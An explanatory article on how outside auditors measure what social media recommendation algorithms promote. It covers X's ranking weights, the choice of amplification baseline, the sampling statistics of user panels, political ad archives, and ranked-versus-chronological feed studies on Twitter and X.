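# Auditing What Recommendation Algorithms Promote

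## Personalised feeds, impressions and what it means to promote an item

Auditing a recommendation algorithm means measuring which items it shows people and how often. Auditors usually do this from outside the company that runs the algorithm. The algorithm is part of a recommender system, software that selects and orders the posts, videos or articles each user of a platform sees. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X all depend on one. People spend an estimated 12 billion hours a day on social media platforms (Wisniak and Belli, 2024, *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*).

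A platform makes a new selection for each user at each visit and keeps the record of those selections on its own servers, whereas anyone can buy a copy of a newspaper and check what was in it. Nobody can tell from their own screen whether X favours one party, or how many teenagers saw a particular dieting video on TikTok. Academics, journalists and campaign groups investigate such questions using methods such as test accounts, volunteers who share their feeds, and random samples of posts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data.

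### How a feed is assembled

The large platforms build their feeds in broadly the same way. A paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University divides the work into three stages: selecting candidate items, ranking them, and assembling the ranked items into a feed. X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code for outsiders to follow these stages in its "For You" feed.

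When a user opens the X app, the software looks up whom the user follows and which posts the user has recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers posts it might show from two sources, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its code. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, a model turns the user and every post into lists of numbers, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

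For each remaining candidate, another model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it or reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

X released the working weights of its recommendation algorithm in August 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and sharing by copied link 20, while "not interested" has −43.2 and a report to moderators −234. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actual likes or reports, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. The average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it needs a large weight to have any noticeable effect.

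If Ana has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested", its score for her on those three terms alone is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001, or about 0.06. If Ben's chances are 2%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the same post scores about −0.20 for him. The post may appear near the top of Ana's feed, while Ben will probably never see it.

Assembling the feed changes the order again. X lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, so that one account does not fill the feed, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Platforms also insert advertisements at this stage, and some manually promote chosen items. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper cites leaked TikTok documents on "heating", in which staff boost a video into feeds until it reaches a set number of views.

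Two people's feeds can diverge at every one of these steps, and each tap or pause then affects the next round of predictions. Suppose a platform has a million eligible posts each day and shows each user 200 of them. If it chose them at random, two users would have one post in common every 25 days on average. In practice, popular posts and common interests increase the overlap, but the design doesn't guarantee any.

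### Impressions and reach

An impression is one showing of an item to a user, as defined by the platform's counting rule. Reach is the number of different users who saw the item at least once. If 1,000 people each see a post three times, the post has 3,000 impressions and a reach of 1,000.

The counting rule matters because apps can load posts that the user never scrolls to. The code from X has one filter for posts already "served" in a session and another for posts the user has already "seen". A video can also be on the screen without playing for any length of time. The invented figures below are for two videos, one near the top of a moderate number of feeds and the other further down in a larger number.

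| What counts as an impression | Video near the top | Video further down |
|---|---|---|
| The app loaded it | 600 | 1,000 |
| It was visible for a moment | 570 | 400 |
| It played for at least three seconds | 90 | 200 |

The lower video has more impressions than the other if the platform counts one when a video loads or plays, but fewer if it counts one when a video becomes visible. An auditor who compares two platforms with different counting rules, or one platform before and after a rule change, may therefore be measuring the difference in rules rather than a difference in promotion.

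Likes, comments and shares are a poor substitute for impressions because many people look at a post without engaging with it. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* that researchers have often asked platforms for impressions alongside these engagement figures.

### Exposure, promotion and effect

"The algorithm spread this video" can be a claim about exposure, promotion or effect. Exposure is what users saw, and impressions and reach measure it directly. Promotion is the difference between the exposure an item had and the exposure it would have had under a baseline, which is some other way of choosing items. Effect is how seeing the item changed people, for instance their mood or their vote.

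Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. If angry people see more angry posts than calm people do, the posts may have made them angry, or the ranking model may have learned what angry people click on. Telling these explanations apart generally takes an experiment that changes what some people see and leaves other people's feeds unchanged.

The word "amplification" is used for both exposure and promotion. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, reviewed definitions from proposed laws and elsewhere, and found that some meant extra reach compared with a counterfactual, while others meant only distribution. One American bill referred to enhancing the prominence of some information "with respect to other information", which showing any item does, because a page has limited room. Other definitions concerned control, and applied when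 the user did not ask for the item or could not tell why it appeared. That is a reasonable complaint, but counting impressions cannot settle it. Wisniak and Belli also found no agreed definition, though they take the usual meaning to be the extra exposure that a recommender system gives an item, which is promotion in the sense above.

How many people see a post is different from how much the ranking algorithm promotes it. Suppose a platform has 200,000 users, half with a ranked feed and half with a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. On Monday a hobbyist with few followers writes a post about beekeeping, which reaches 10 people in the chronological half and 60 in the ranked half. The algorithm promoted the post, since users with the ranked feed were six times as likely to see it as those with the chronological feed. This is an amplification ratio of 500%, on a scale where 0% means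 equally likely, yet only 0.06% of users with the ranked feed saw the post. On Tuesday the prime minister reposts it, and it reaches 40,000 people in each half. Now 40% of all users have seen the post that day, but the amplification ratio is 0% because both groups were equally likely to see it.

### Choosing a baseline

The comparisons so far used a chronological baseline. Suppose the baseline is instead random selection, with each user seeing 200 posts out of a million. A given post would then reach about 20 people in a group of 100,000. Monday's 60 is three times that baseline, and Tuesday's 40,000 is 2,000 times, although the chronological comparison put Tuesday's promotion at zero. Both results are correct, but they rank the two days in opposite orders.

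Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological baseline shows what ranking adds, taking the user's list of followed accounts as given. This baseline is a natural choice where following is central to the product, and it has the advantage that real people use such feeds. But platforms also recommend accounts to follow, so the recommender partly shapes the list. Date order is not neutral either. It gives more room to accounts that post often, offers no defence against spam, and can carry more material that comes close to breaking the rules, as Stray and colleagues note. On Facebook, the baseline would also require a decision about whether to include group posts, or posts on which friends have commented. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless.

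A random baseline assumes that every post is equally worth showing to every user. The auditor has to decide which posts to draw from, including which languages and time period to cover and whether to include spam. Any feed that people would willingly use will differ enormously from a random one, so a large difference is not in itself a sign of a problem. This baseline also attributes to the algorithm choices that users made themselves by following someone.

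An auditor can also use all available posts as the baseline instead of a hypothetical feed. If videos on some topic make up 1% of uploads and 3% of impressions, they get three times the impressions that their share of uploads would predict. For a category of posts, this baseline equals the expected share in a random draw from the same pool. The method assumes that supply is the right baseline, which is doubtful for two reasons. Viewers may have searched for those videos, and people who post for an audience learn what the algorithm promotes and make more of it, so the supply has already adapted to the system being audited.

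The baseline could also be a standard textbook algorithm or an earlier version of the platform's own. An amplification figure means very little unless the auditor states which baseline it uses. Twitter could measure its baseline because it had kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline. Without such a group, the auditor must simulate the alternative feed and guess how people would have behaved in it, which is hard because people post differently when the algorithm changes.

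### Why published code does not settle the matter

X has said it wants people to be able to find out for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). Even if the ranking code is public, reading it may not be enough for an audit.

Twitter first released ranking code on 31 March 2023, without the trained models or the data behind them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that these omissions matter so much because the code sets out how to train a model, but the model learns how to rank from records of what users did. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Even the effect of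 an explicit rule on exposure was hard to work out. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, but only Twitter could know how much this increased their reach, and only if it had run an experiment. The increase could be less than double or more than fourfold, because a higher score moves a tweet up the feed, more people react to it, and their reactions alter later predictions.

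The 2026 releases filled some of these gaps. When X published new code in January, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that preferences once visible in the code now sat inside the trained model, which had learned that anger keeps people on the platform. His claim is plausible but can't be tested from the code. In May X added a miniature trained model that anyone can run. In August it added the scoring weights, its training code and synthetic data for experiments. The live model's trained parameters are still missing, according to an anonymous guide to the repository, *What's missing* (2026).

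Even with the live model, an outsider without real users' histories could score posts only for invented users. Stray and colleagues point out that users may not see much of a certain type of content even if it has a high weight, because how much they see also depends on how much of it other people produce.

### What an auditor can sample

That leaves observing what the system actually shows. An auditor who cannot observe everything has to draw a sample, and there are four kinds of thing to draw it from:

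- **Accounts.** The auditor sets up test accounts, has them follow or watch chosen things, and records what the platform recommends. This gives close control over each account's behaviour, but no real person is behind it.
- **People.** The auditor recruits a panel of real users and records their feeds with their consent, or asks users to donate the viewing histories that platforms hold on them. The exposure is real, but only for those who agree to take part.
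- **Posts.** The auditor draws at random from everything users have posted and looks up how many views each post received. An obscure post is as likely to enter the sample as a famous one.
- **Impressions.** The auditor draws at random from the log of all showings, so that a post with a million impressions is a million times likelier to come up than a post with one. This suits estimates of prevalence, the share of all impressions that fall in some category, but the platform holds the log.

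The alternative to sampling is a complete count of the impressions each item received across a whole platform or country, which only the platform can produce. This would show how often each item appeared, however small its audience, but it would not measure promotion, because it includes no baseline. It also would not show how many people saw an item, since 50,000 impressions may be 50,000 people who saw a post once or 5,000 who saw it ten times.

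## Why a sample of users misses an item shown to few people

A hypothetical platform has 100 million users who each see 200 items a day, for a total of 20 billion impressions. One day, item A reaches 10 million users and item B reaches 20,000, and nobody sees either item twice. B could be a video that teaches teenagers to hide an eating disorder, or an ad that gives voters in one town the wrong polling date. An auditor picks a random panel of 1,000 users and records everything the platform shows them that day.

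One user in ten saw A, so about 100 panel members will have it in their records. In 95% of such panels, the auditor's estimate of its reach will fall between roughly 8.1 and 11.9 million users. Only one user in 5,000 saw B, so the most likely number of panel members who saw it is zero.

### The chance of recording an item

Call the share of users who saw an item p. A panel member picked at random missed the item with probability 1 − p, and all n members missed it with probability (1 − p)^n. The panel therefore records the item at least once with probability

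1 − (1 − p)^n

For B, the share of users who saw it, p, is 0.0002. In a panel of n = 1,000 people, the chance that everyone missed it is 0.9998^1,000, or about 82%, so the chance of recording it is about 18%. To have a 95% chance, the auditor needs (1 − p)^n to be 5%, which takes roughly 3/p people, or about 15,000 for B. A panel of 1,000 has at least a 95% chance of recording an item only if about 300,000 people or more saw it.

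Recording the panel for longer does not help if B's audience stays at 20,000. A month of records will contain many more items, but the panel will still include no more of the people who saw B.

Even if one panel member saw B, that gives very little idea of how many people it reached. The natural estimate is one user in 1,000, or 100,000 people, which is five times too high. The 95% interval runs from about 2,500 users to 556,000. If the item had reached 2,500 users, a panel of this size would have had only a 2.5% chance of recording it at all, and if it had reached 556,000, the chance of recording it no more than once would also have been 2.5%. No count of panel members corresponds to a reach between zero and 100,000, so every item as small as B will look either absent or much bigger than it is.

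### Measuring a category instead of an item

Suppose the platform carries 1,000 items like B, all promoting extreme dieting, each with a separate audience of 20,000. Together they account for 20 million impressions, or 0.1% of the total. The panel records 200,000 impressions a day, so about 200 will be of dieting items. In 95% of panels the count will be within about 12% of that, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

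The same records are nearly useless for studying the individual items. On average, 819 of the thousand items will not appear at all, 164 will appear once and about 17 will appear more than once. The auditor can report that the platform showed dieting content about 20 million times in a day, but cannot name most of the items or say which of them spread furthest.

The auditor has to define the category before looking at the records. Any large collection of rare items contains a few that look like a pattern by chance, and a category defined to fit the items found will seem more common than it is. Because the category has to be defined first, category estimates are of little use against harms nobody has thought of yet.

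Viewing histories from real users support estimates of this kind. In TikTok data from the research project Cybersecurity for Democracy, men were 12.5% more likely to see Trump videos, according to NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?*. Calculating that figure didn't require knowing how many people saw any single video. The figure measures exposure, not promotion, and the project's co-director, Damon McCoy, said it was an open question how much of the gap came from the algorithm rather than from what people wanted to watch.

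An auditor with access to the platform's log could skip the panel and draw impressions at random. This does not rescue B either:

| | Item A | Item B | 1,000 items like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all impressions | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Expected sightings by a panel of 1,000 (200,000 impressions) | 100 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Expected sightings in 100,000 random impressions | 50 | 0.1 | 100 |

B accounts for one impression in a million. The auditor would need about 3 million random impressions for a 95% chance of finding it, and a person or a program would have to label each one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes typical set-ups in which platforms label between 10,000 and 100,000 impressions a day.

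### When the same people see most of it

The thousand dieting items had separate audiences, so nobody saw more than one. A recommender system that learns from each pause on an item is likely to show several of them to the same person. Suppose the same 20 million impressions go to only 2 million users, who each see ten dieting items a day. The expected number of sightings in the panel is still 200, but they now come from about 20 people. A panel that happens to include 12 such people will record about 120 sightings, and one that includes 28 will record about 280. The number of these people now limits the precision of the estimate, however many impressions each contributes.

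Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of impressions recorded per person, and ρ is the correlation between two impressions from the same person's feed. ρ is 0 when each person's feed is as mixed as the whole platform's, and 1 when each feed has either only dieting items or none. The formula comes from the variance of a person's count of dieting items. This count is a sum of m yes-or-no observations, so its variance contains m terms for the observations themselves and m(m − 1) terms for pairs of them, each ρ times as large as a term for a single observation. Dividing by the m terms that independent observations would give leaves 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

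For the 2 million users, ρ is only about 0.05, but with m = 200 the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The panel's 200,000 impressions therefore carry as much information about the category as 18,000 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of 11, from about 14% of the estimate to about 46%. The 100,000 random impressions come from almost 100,000 different users and have a margin of about 20%, less than half the panel's, even though there are half as many of them. If the auditor has to use a panel, adding 1,000 new people will improve the estimate more than following the same 1,000 for another day.

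Panels do have the advantage of helping to measure how many users saw a type of content. Dieting content makes up 0.1% of impressions whether 20 million people see one item each or 2 million see ten, and a random sample of impressions would look almost the same in both cases. To find the share of users who saw at least one such item, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* suggests sampling users first and then impressions within each user's feed.

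The detection formula holds only if every user is equally likely to be on the panel. Suppose the platform has a million teenage users, and all 20,000 people who saw B are among them. A random panel of 1,000 contains about ten teenagers, and the chance of recording B is still 18%. If the auditor recruits only adults, the chance is zero, however large the panel is. Weighting, which counts members of an under-represented group more heavily, cannot correct this because the panel has no teenagers to weight.

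An auditor who suspects that B went to teenagers can recruit them on purpose. One teenager in 50 saw it, so recruiting 150 teenagers gives a 95% chance of recording it, while a sample of all ages would need 15,000 users for the same chance. Finding 150 teenagers by approaching users at random would still mean approaching about 15,000 people, but asking someone's age is much less work than recording their feed. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper about audits of data releases, describes the same trade-off and estimates that collecting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of a population may mean screening about 25,000.

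This works only if the auditor can guess the audience and recognise its members. An algorithm may have chosen B's viewers because they lingered on weight-loss videos last week, and an auditor cannot set a recruitment quota for that behaviour. Only the platforms know who their users are, as AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* points out, and outsiders cannot build a representative sample without that information.

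### How far real feeds overlap

Most of the videos that a panel of TikTok users sees seem to have only one viewer on the panel. *SILC* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) collected the viewing histories of 100 TikTok users, each covering between 170 and 450 days. Each user saw 332 videos a day on average, and together they saw 3.9 million different videos. Only 23% of those videos had more than one viewer in the group.

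The researchers wanted to know how often a delivery network could reuse a stored copy of a video, and they considered the overlap large for that purpose. Even in a smaller test, in which 44 of the users watched TikTok for 20 minutes each, 93 videos appeared in more than one feed. An auditor has more reason to look at the other 77%. If the 100 users had been a random sample of TikTok's billion users, a video seen by only one of them would have an estimated reach of between about 250,000 and 54 million people.

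The users were not a random sample. Sixty per cent were aged 18 to 24, none was over 44, and 72% lived in North America. People that similar have probably seen more of the same videos than 100 random users would have. The collection also leaves out every video that none of them saw, and those are more often obscure. For both reasons, 23% probably overstates how much random users have in common, although the share would rise with a larger group.

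Accounts that behave identically get different feeds too. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran pairs of test accounts with the same settings and behaviour in early 2025. The hashtags in the paired accounts' feeds were only about 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in an earlier study. Hashtag similarity is weaker evidence of overlap, because two different videos can share a hashtag and because the result depends heavily on the measure. When the researchers counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched, even in part, accounts with the same set-up scored between 80% and 90%.

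A panel large enough to catch an item like B would be hard to recruit. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users to request their viewing histories from the company and donate them. Only 187 took part, and 107 supplied usable histories. At that rate, recruiting a panel of 15,000 users with usable histories would take more than 220,000 invitations.

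### What a total for each item adds

The platform can easily find B because its log holds all 20,000 showings. If it published the number of impressions for every item, the list would show B with 20,000 impressions, with no sampling involved. The auditor would still need a way to search the list, for instance by keyword or account.

A partial list lacks this advantage. Mozilla recommends that platforms publish information on the posts, creators and links with the most views. Such a ranking would include A and leave out B. Public view counters help only an auditor who already knows that an item exists. Masood and colleagues could look up play counts for the videos in their histories, but about a third had been deleted or were otherwise unavailable by the time they checked.

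An auditor cannot tell from a total who saw the item. If the algorithm had shown B to a cross-section of users, about 200 of its 20,000 viewers would have been teenagers, but if it had picked B out for teenagers, all 20,000 would have been. An auditor concerned about eating disorders needs to know which happened, so the platform has to break the total down, in this case by age.

### Political advertising archives as a precedent

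Platforms already publish figures of this kind for advertisements. On Facebook, an advertiser could show a message to a few thousand chosen people without anyone else knowing that it existed. *Platform ad archives* (Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues, 2019) explains that a politician could make conflicting promises to different groups this way, whereas everyone can see a television advertisement and hold the politician to it. Facebook gave British and American investigators selected data on advertisements from the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election of 2016, but not until well over a year after the votes.

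In October 2017 three US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act. It would have made large platforms publish each political advertisement with a description of the targeted audience and the number of views, according to the law firm Wiley's *The Dramatic Domestic Effects of the Proposed Honest Ads Act*. Within days of the proposal, Facebook announced its own archive. Leerssen and colleagues interpret this and similar moves by Google and Twitter as an attempt to stave off binding rules. The bill stalled. When it came back in 2023, its text, available from GovInfo, stated that only the large platforms know the exact audience and number of impressions of an online advertisement.

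When the archive opened in May 2018, Facebook promised in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (2018) that anyone in the world could look up an advertisement's budget, how many people had seen it, and their age, location and gender. One early entry was an anti-immigration advertisement by John Rose, a congressional candidate in Tennessee. Fortune (2018) reported that it had between 1,000 and 5,000 impressions and that most of the people who saw it were men aged 35 to 44. A panel of 1,000 on the invented platform would have at most a 5% chance of recording an advertisement that small, but anyone could find this one by searching the archive for "immigration".

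*An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) compared three archives and found that Twitter gave exact impression counts, while Facebook and Google published only ranges. A range is often good enough for a single small advertisement, but the uncertainty adds up when researchers total many of them. In *Theme Analysis of Political Facebook Ads in the 2021 Dutch General Election* (2022), a typical range is 1,000 to 2,000 impressions, so a party with 500 such advertisements could have had anything from 500,000 to a million impressions. Google's ranges were wider still, with only five bands for all advertisements, and the dashboard favstats reports severe difficulties in turning them into totals for each party.

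*Evolution of Digital Advertising Strategies during the 2020 US Presidential Primary* (2020) used the archive to study 26 official campaign accounts, and found identical advertisements that had each gone to an audience in a different state. Facebook's delivery algorithm also influences who sees an advertisement, but it was unlikely to have limited one to a single state without instructions from the campaign. Without the archive's breakdowns by state, the totals would have made these look like several copies of one national advertisement.

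A platform's breakdown of an audience covers only the categories the platform chooses to supply. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) reports that even advertisers, who get more detail than the public, could not see how an advertisement's audience divided by political leaning. Panels can fill some of that gap, since researchers can ask members about their politics. The news organisation ProPublica collected political advertisements from the Facebook feeds of people in a YouGov survey, and classed more than 70% of the advertisements as highly targeted by ideology. Most had gone to at least twice as many people on one side of politics as on the other. The strength of this evidence depends on how many panel members saw each advertisement. If exactly three saw one, and each belonged to one side or the other, the split had to be at least two to one.

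The archives also had gaps. Facebook had to decide which advertisements were political, and Leerssen and colleagues report that it missed some about civil rights, gun rights and health care. They proposed including every advertisement instead. The DSA now requires the largest platforms in the EU to do this, and to list the total number of users each advertisement reached. *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, found that Meta and Snapchat gave exact figures for reach, and that Meta also broke them down by place, gender and age. TikTok and Google gave bands such as "1K–10K". If the next band is 10K–100K, B would share it with items that reached half as many people and items that reached nearly five times as many. Some advertisements had no listed total because they were missing from the archive, including most of those that ÖIAT found in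 Snapchat feeds.

Sampling is still necessary when a platform has an advertising archive. Rob Leathern, whose team built Facebook's archive, argues in *The One Simple Trick to Measuring Abuse in Tech's $440 Billion Ads* (2024) that archives let people find particular advertisements but don't show what share of all advertising is abusive. He wants platforms to release a random sample of advertisements every day, large enough to give monthly estimates for each country. Researchers could use these samples to measure how common a category such as scams is, and would still use the archive to find a particular scam.

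The rules on advertising archives do not cover most of what recommender systems show. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the DSA defines an advertisement as a message that a platform displays in return for payment. Archives must also include posts that their creators declare to be commercial, but ÖIAT found that creators often fail to declare commercial posts. A platform therefore has to publish the reach of a video that an advertiser pays to show to 20,000 teenagers, but the archive rules do not apply if the algorithm shows them the same video for free and nobody has declared it commercial.

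## Ranked and chronological feeds compared on Twitter and X

No archive lists the posts that a feed algorithm promotes for free, so auditors measure this promotion by comparing what people see in a ranked feed with what they see in a chronological one. Twitter's researchers did this in 2020 using the company's logs of millions of accounts. In 2023, after Twitter had become X, four academics did it without the company's help. They paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned feed and, if willing, to run a browser extension.

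### The accounts Twitter left unranked

When Twitter started ranking its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed posts and reposts from the accounts each user followed, newest first. Another random 4% had the same ranked timeline as most other users and served as a comparison group. Twitter set up the experiment to check whether changes to its ranking worked. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) later used the two groups to study tweets by members of national legislatures from April to August 2020. Twitter had 186 million daily users at the time, of whom about 9.3 million were in the experiment, including nearly 2 million in the chronological group.

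Twitter still suggested accounts for the chronological group to follow, showed them trending topics and sent them notifications, so the experiment tested only the ranking of the home timeline. Some people in the ranked group sometimes saw a chronological timeline, because the phone app let them switch temporarily. The researchers still counted them as ranked users, which would tend to make the groups look more alike.

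Twitter logged an impression when at least half of a tweet's area stayed visible for 500 milliseconds. Half a second is too short to read most tweets, but the threshold excluded most of those that users scrolled past quickly. The rule was built into the app, so the researchers could not test whether a different one would change their results.

### Calculating the amplification ratio

For each day, the researchers took a set of tweets, such as all those by one party's legislators, and counted how many people in each group had seen at least one of them. The ranked group was four times the size of the chronological group, so they compared its count with four times the chronological count:

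amplification ratio = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

R is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the tweets, and C is the number in the chronological group. If 5,999 people in the ranked group and 999 in the chronological group saw a party's tweets, the ratio is 6,000 / 4,000 − 1, or 50%.

The added 1 and 4 prevent a division by zero when nobody in the chronological group saw the tweets. They barely change the result for a large audience but distort it for a small one. If 20 people in the ranked group and five in the chronological group saw a tweet, both groups were equally likely to see it, yet the formula gives −12.5%. If 20 people in the ranked group saw it and nobody in the chronological group did, the result is 425%, a number that depends entirely on the added constants.

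The formula counts people, so someone who saw 50 of a party's tweets in a day adds no more than someone who saw one. It also uses the total number of accounts Twitter assigned to each group, including accounts whose owners didn't open the app that day. If ranking makes people visit more often, the ratio rises for almost any set of tweets, even if the ranking favours none of them.

### Parties and politicians in seven countries

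The researchers found 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They included only countries with at least 100,000 accounts in the chronological group, a sample of 1% of all Twitter accounts. This ruled out Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands.

All the major parties had ratios above 0%, and some exceeded 200%. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right had a significantly higher ratio than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the seventh, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals had 43% and the Conservatives 167%. Canadians with the ranked feed were therefore 1.43 times as likely to see a Liberal legislator's tweet on a given day as those with the chronological feed, and 2.67 times as likely to see a Conservative's. In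 the UK, Labour had 112% and the Conservatives 176%. The results in both countries were similar when the researchers left out party leaders and other senior figures.

Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower ratios than mainstream parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that ranking favours the extremes. Being in government made no consistent difference.

The pattern disappeared when Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician in the US, the UK and Canada. They found no significant association between a politician's ratio and their party. Some politicians had ratios as high as 400%, while others reached fewer people in the ranked group than in the chronological one.

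Both results can be true because politicians in a party share some of their audience. Here is an invented example with two parties of two politicians each, and two groups of users of equal size:

| People who saw a tweet by | Chronological group | Ranked group | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician in party A | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Either politician in party A | 200 | 300 | 50% |
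| Each politician in party B | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Either politician in party B | 200 | 400 | 100% |

Ranking doubles the audience of each of the four politicians. In party A, 100 people in the ranked group see tweets by both politicians, and the party's total counts each of those people once. Party B's total is higher because its two politicians' audiences don't overlap.

Overlap could therefore explain the gap in Canada, although the researchers did not show that it did. A few very prominent politicians could also have raised a party's total, whereas in the comparison of individuals a backbencher counts as much as a leader. The party figures show that ranking enlarged the right's combined audience more than the left's, but not that Twitter promoted a typical Conservative more than a typical Liberal.

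For American news, the result depended on whose ratings were used to classify outlets as left-wing or right-wing. The researchers studied about 100 million tweets with links to news articles, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified strongly partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and those on the right slightly more than those on the left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, outlets on the partisan left had an unusually low amplification ratio of 10.5%, and most other differences were small.

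### How the two groups influenced each other

People in the chronological group could still follow people with ranked feeds. Suppose Ana has a ranked feed and sees a senator's tweet only because Twitter's algorithm recommends it. She reposts it, and Ben, who follows her, sees it in his chronological feed. Ben's view counts toward the baseline, which is supposed to show the tweet's reach without the algorithm, even though he saw the tweet because of the algorithm.

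Huszár and colleagues consider it a basic limit of their study that one person's feed could affect what another person saw, which biases the estimate of ranking's effect. They expect this influence to make the groups more alike, so their ratios probably understate the effect. That is a reasonable guess for each party separately, but it is harder to predict how the influence changes the gap between parties. If one party's supporters repost more of what the algorithm shows them, they raise that party's baseline more and lower its ratio.

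The chronological group also can't show what Twitter would have been like if nobody had a ranked feed, because politicians wrote their tweets for an audience that mostly had one. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had changed the algorithm under study.

Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams also had to approve the paper before publication. According to the researchers, nobody asked for changes at that stage, and they knew of no case of Twitter blocking a paper. Earlier in the project, the policy team had suggested adding countries, and several teams had asked for a second set of media ratings. Both changes probably improved the study. The researchers had originally planned to study abuse and misinformation as well, but chose politics because they could get better outside data on it.

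### An audit of racial bias by county

Twitter also used its impression logs to test whether its ranking favoured authors from some racial groups. The company did not record users' race, so Belli, Yee and colleagues compared US counties in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022). They assigned tens of millions of users to the counties where they logged in most often, and took each county's racial make-up from the Census Bureau.

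Authors with more followers or more tweets usually get more impressions. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a normalised count for everyone who tweeted between 1 and 9 September 2021:

normalised impressions = unique impressions / ((1 + tweets) × (1 + followers))

"Unique" means repeated views by the same reader count once. An author with 99 followers who posts nine tweets and receives 200 unique impressions scores 200 / (10 × 100), or 0.2. The researchers called users "amplified" if they scored above the US median, and tested whether a county's share of amplified users varied with its racial make-up.

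The share of amplified users varied a little with a county's racial makeup. Belli and colleagues weighted counties by their number of Twitter users and found that the share of amplified users was about 1.5 percentage points lower where the White share of the population was ten points higher, and about 0.5 points higher where the Black share was ten points higher. They describe the result for Black residents as not significant, but their 95% interval, 0.3 to 0.7 points, excludes zero. "Very small" would be more accurate, since the Black share of the population explained less than 1% of the variation between counties.

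This is weak evidence about individuals, because the amplified users in a mostly Black county could all be White. The researchers also did not control for whether a county was urban or rural, which could affect both its racial make-up and how widely its residents' tweets spread. The audit has no chronological baseline, because it counts only impressions in ranked feeds. An author whose followers rarely open the app will have a low count however the algorithm treats the tweets. The normalised count therefore measures exposure per follower and tweet, and can't separate the effect of ranking from other influences on exposure.

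### Recording feeds without X's help

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to compare the two feeds in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one tab and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed surveys at both the start and the end.

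To find out what the feeds contained, the researchers offered participants extra money to run a Chrome extension on a desktop computer. The extension saved the first 100 posts from both of the participant's feeds to a file that the participant then uploaded. At the start, 784 people did this, and at the end 599 did. A language model, Llama 3, classified the posts by political leaning and type of account, and the researchers checked samples of its classifications against human judgements.

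The comparison differs from Twitter's in an important way. Twitter compared different people with different feeds, whereas the extension recorded both feeds for the same person. Differences in interests or in the accounts people follow therefore cannot explain the results:

| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 points |
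| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 point |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 points |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 points |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 points |

The last column comes from regressions that compare each person's two feeds, so it does not exactly equal the gap between the averages. The biggest change was in news, which fell by more than half. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample that was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. The conservative share of the political posts people saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

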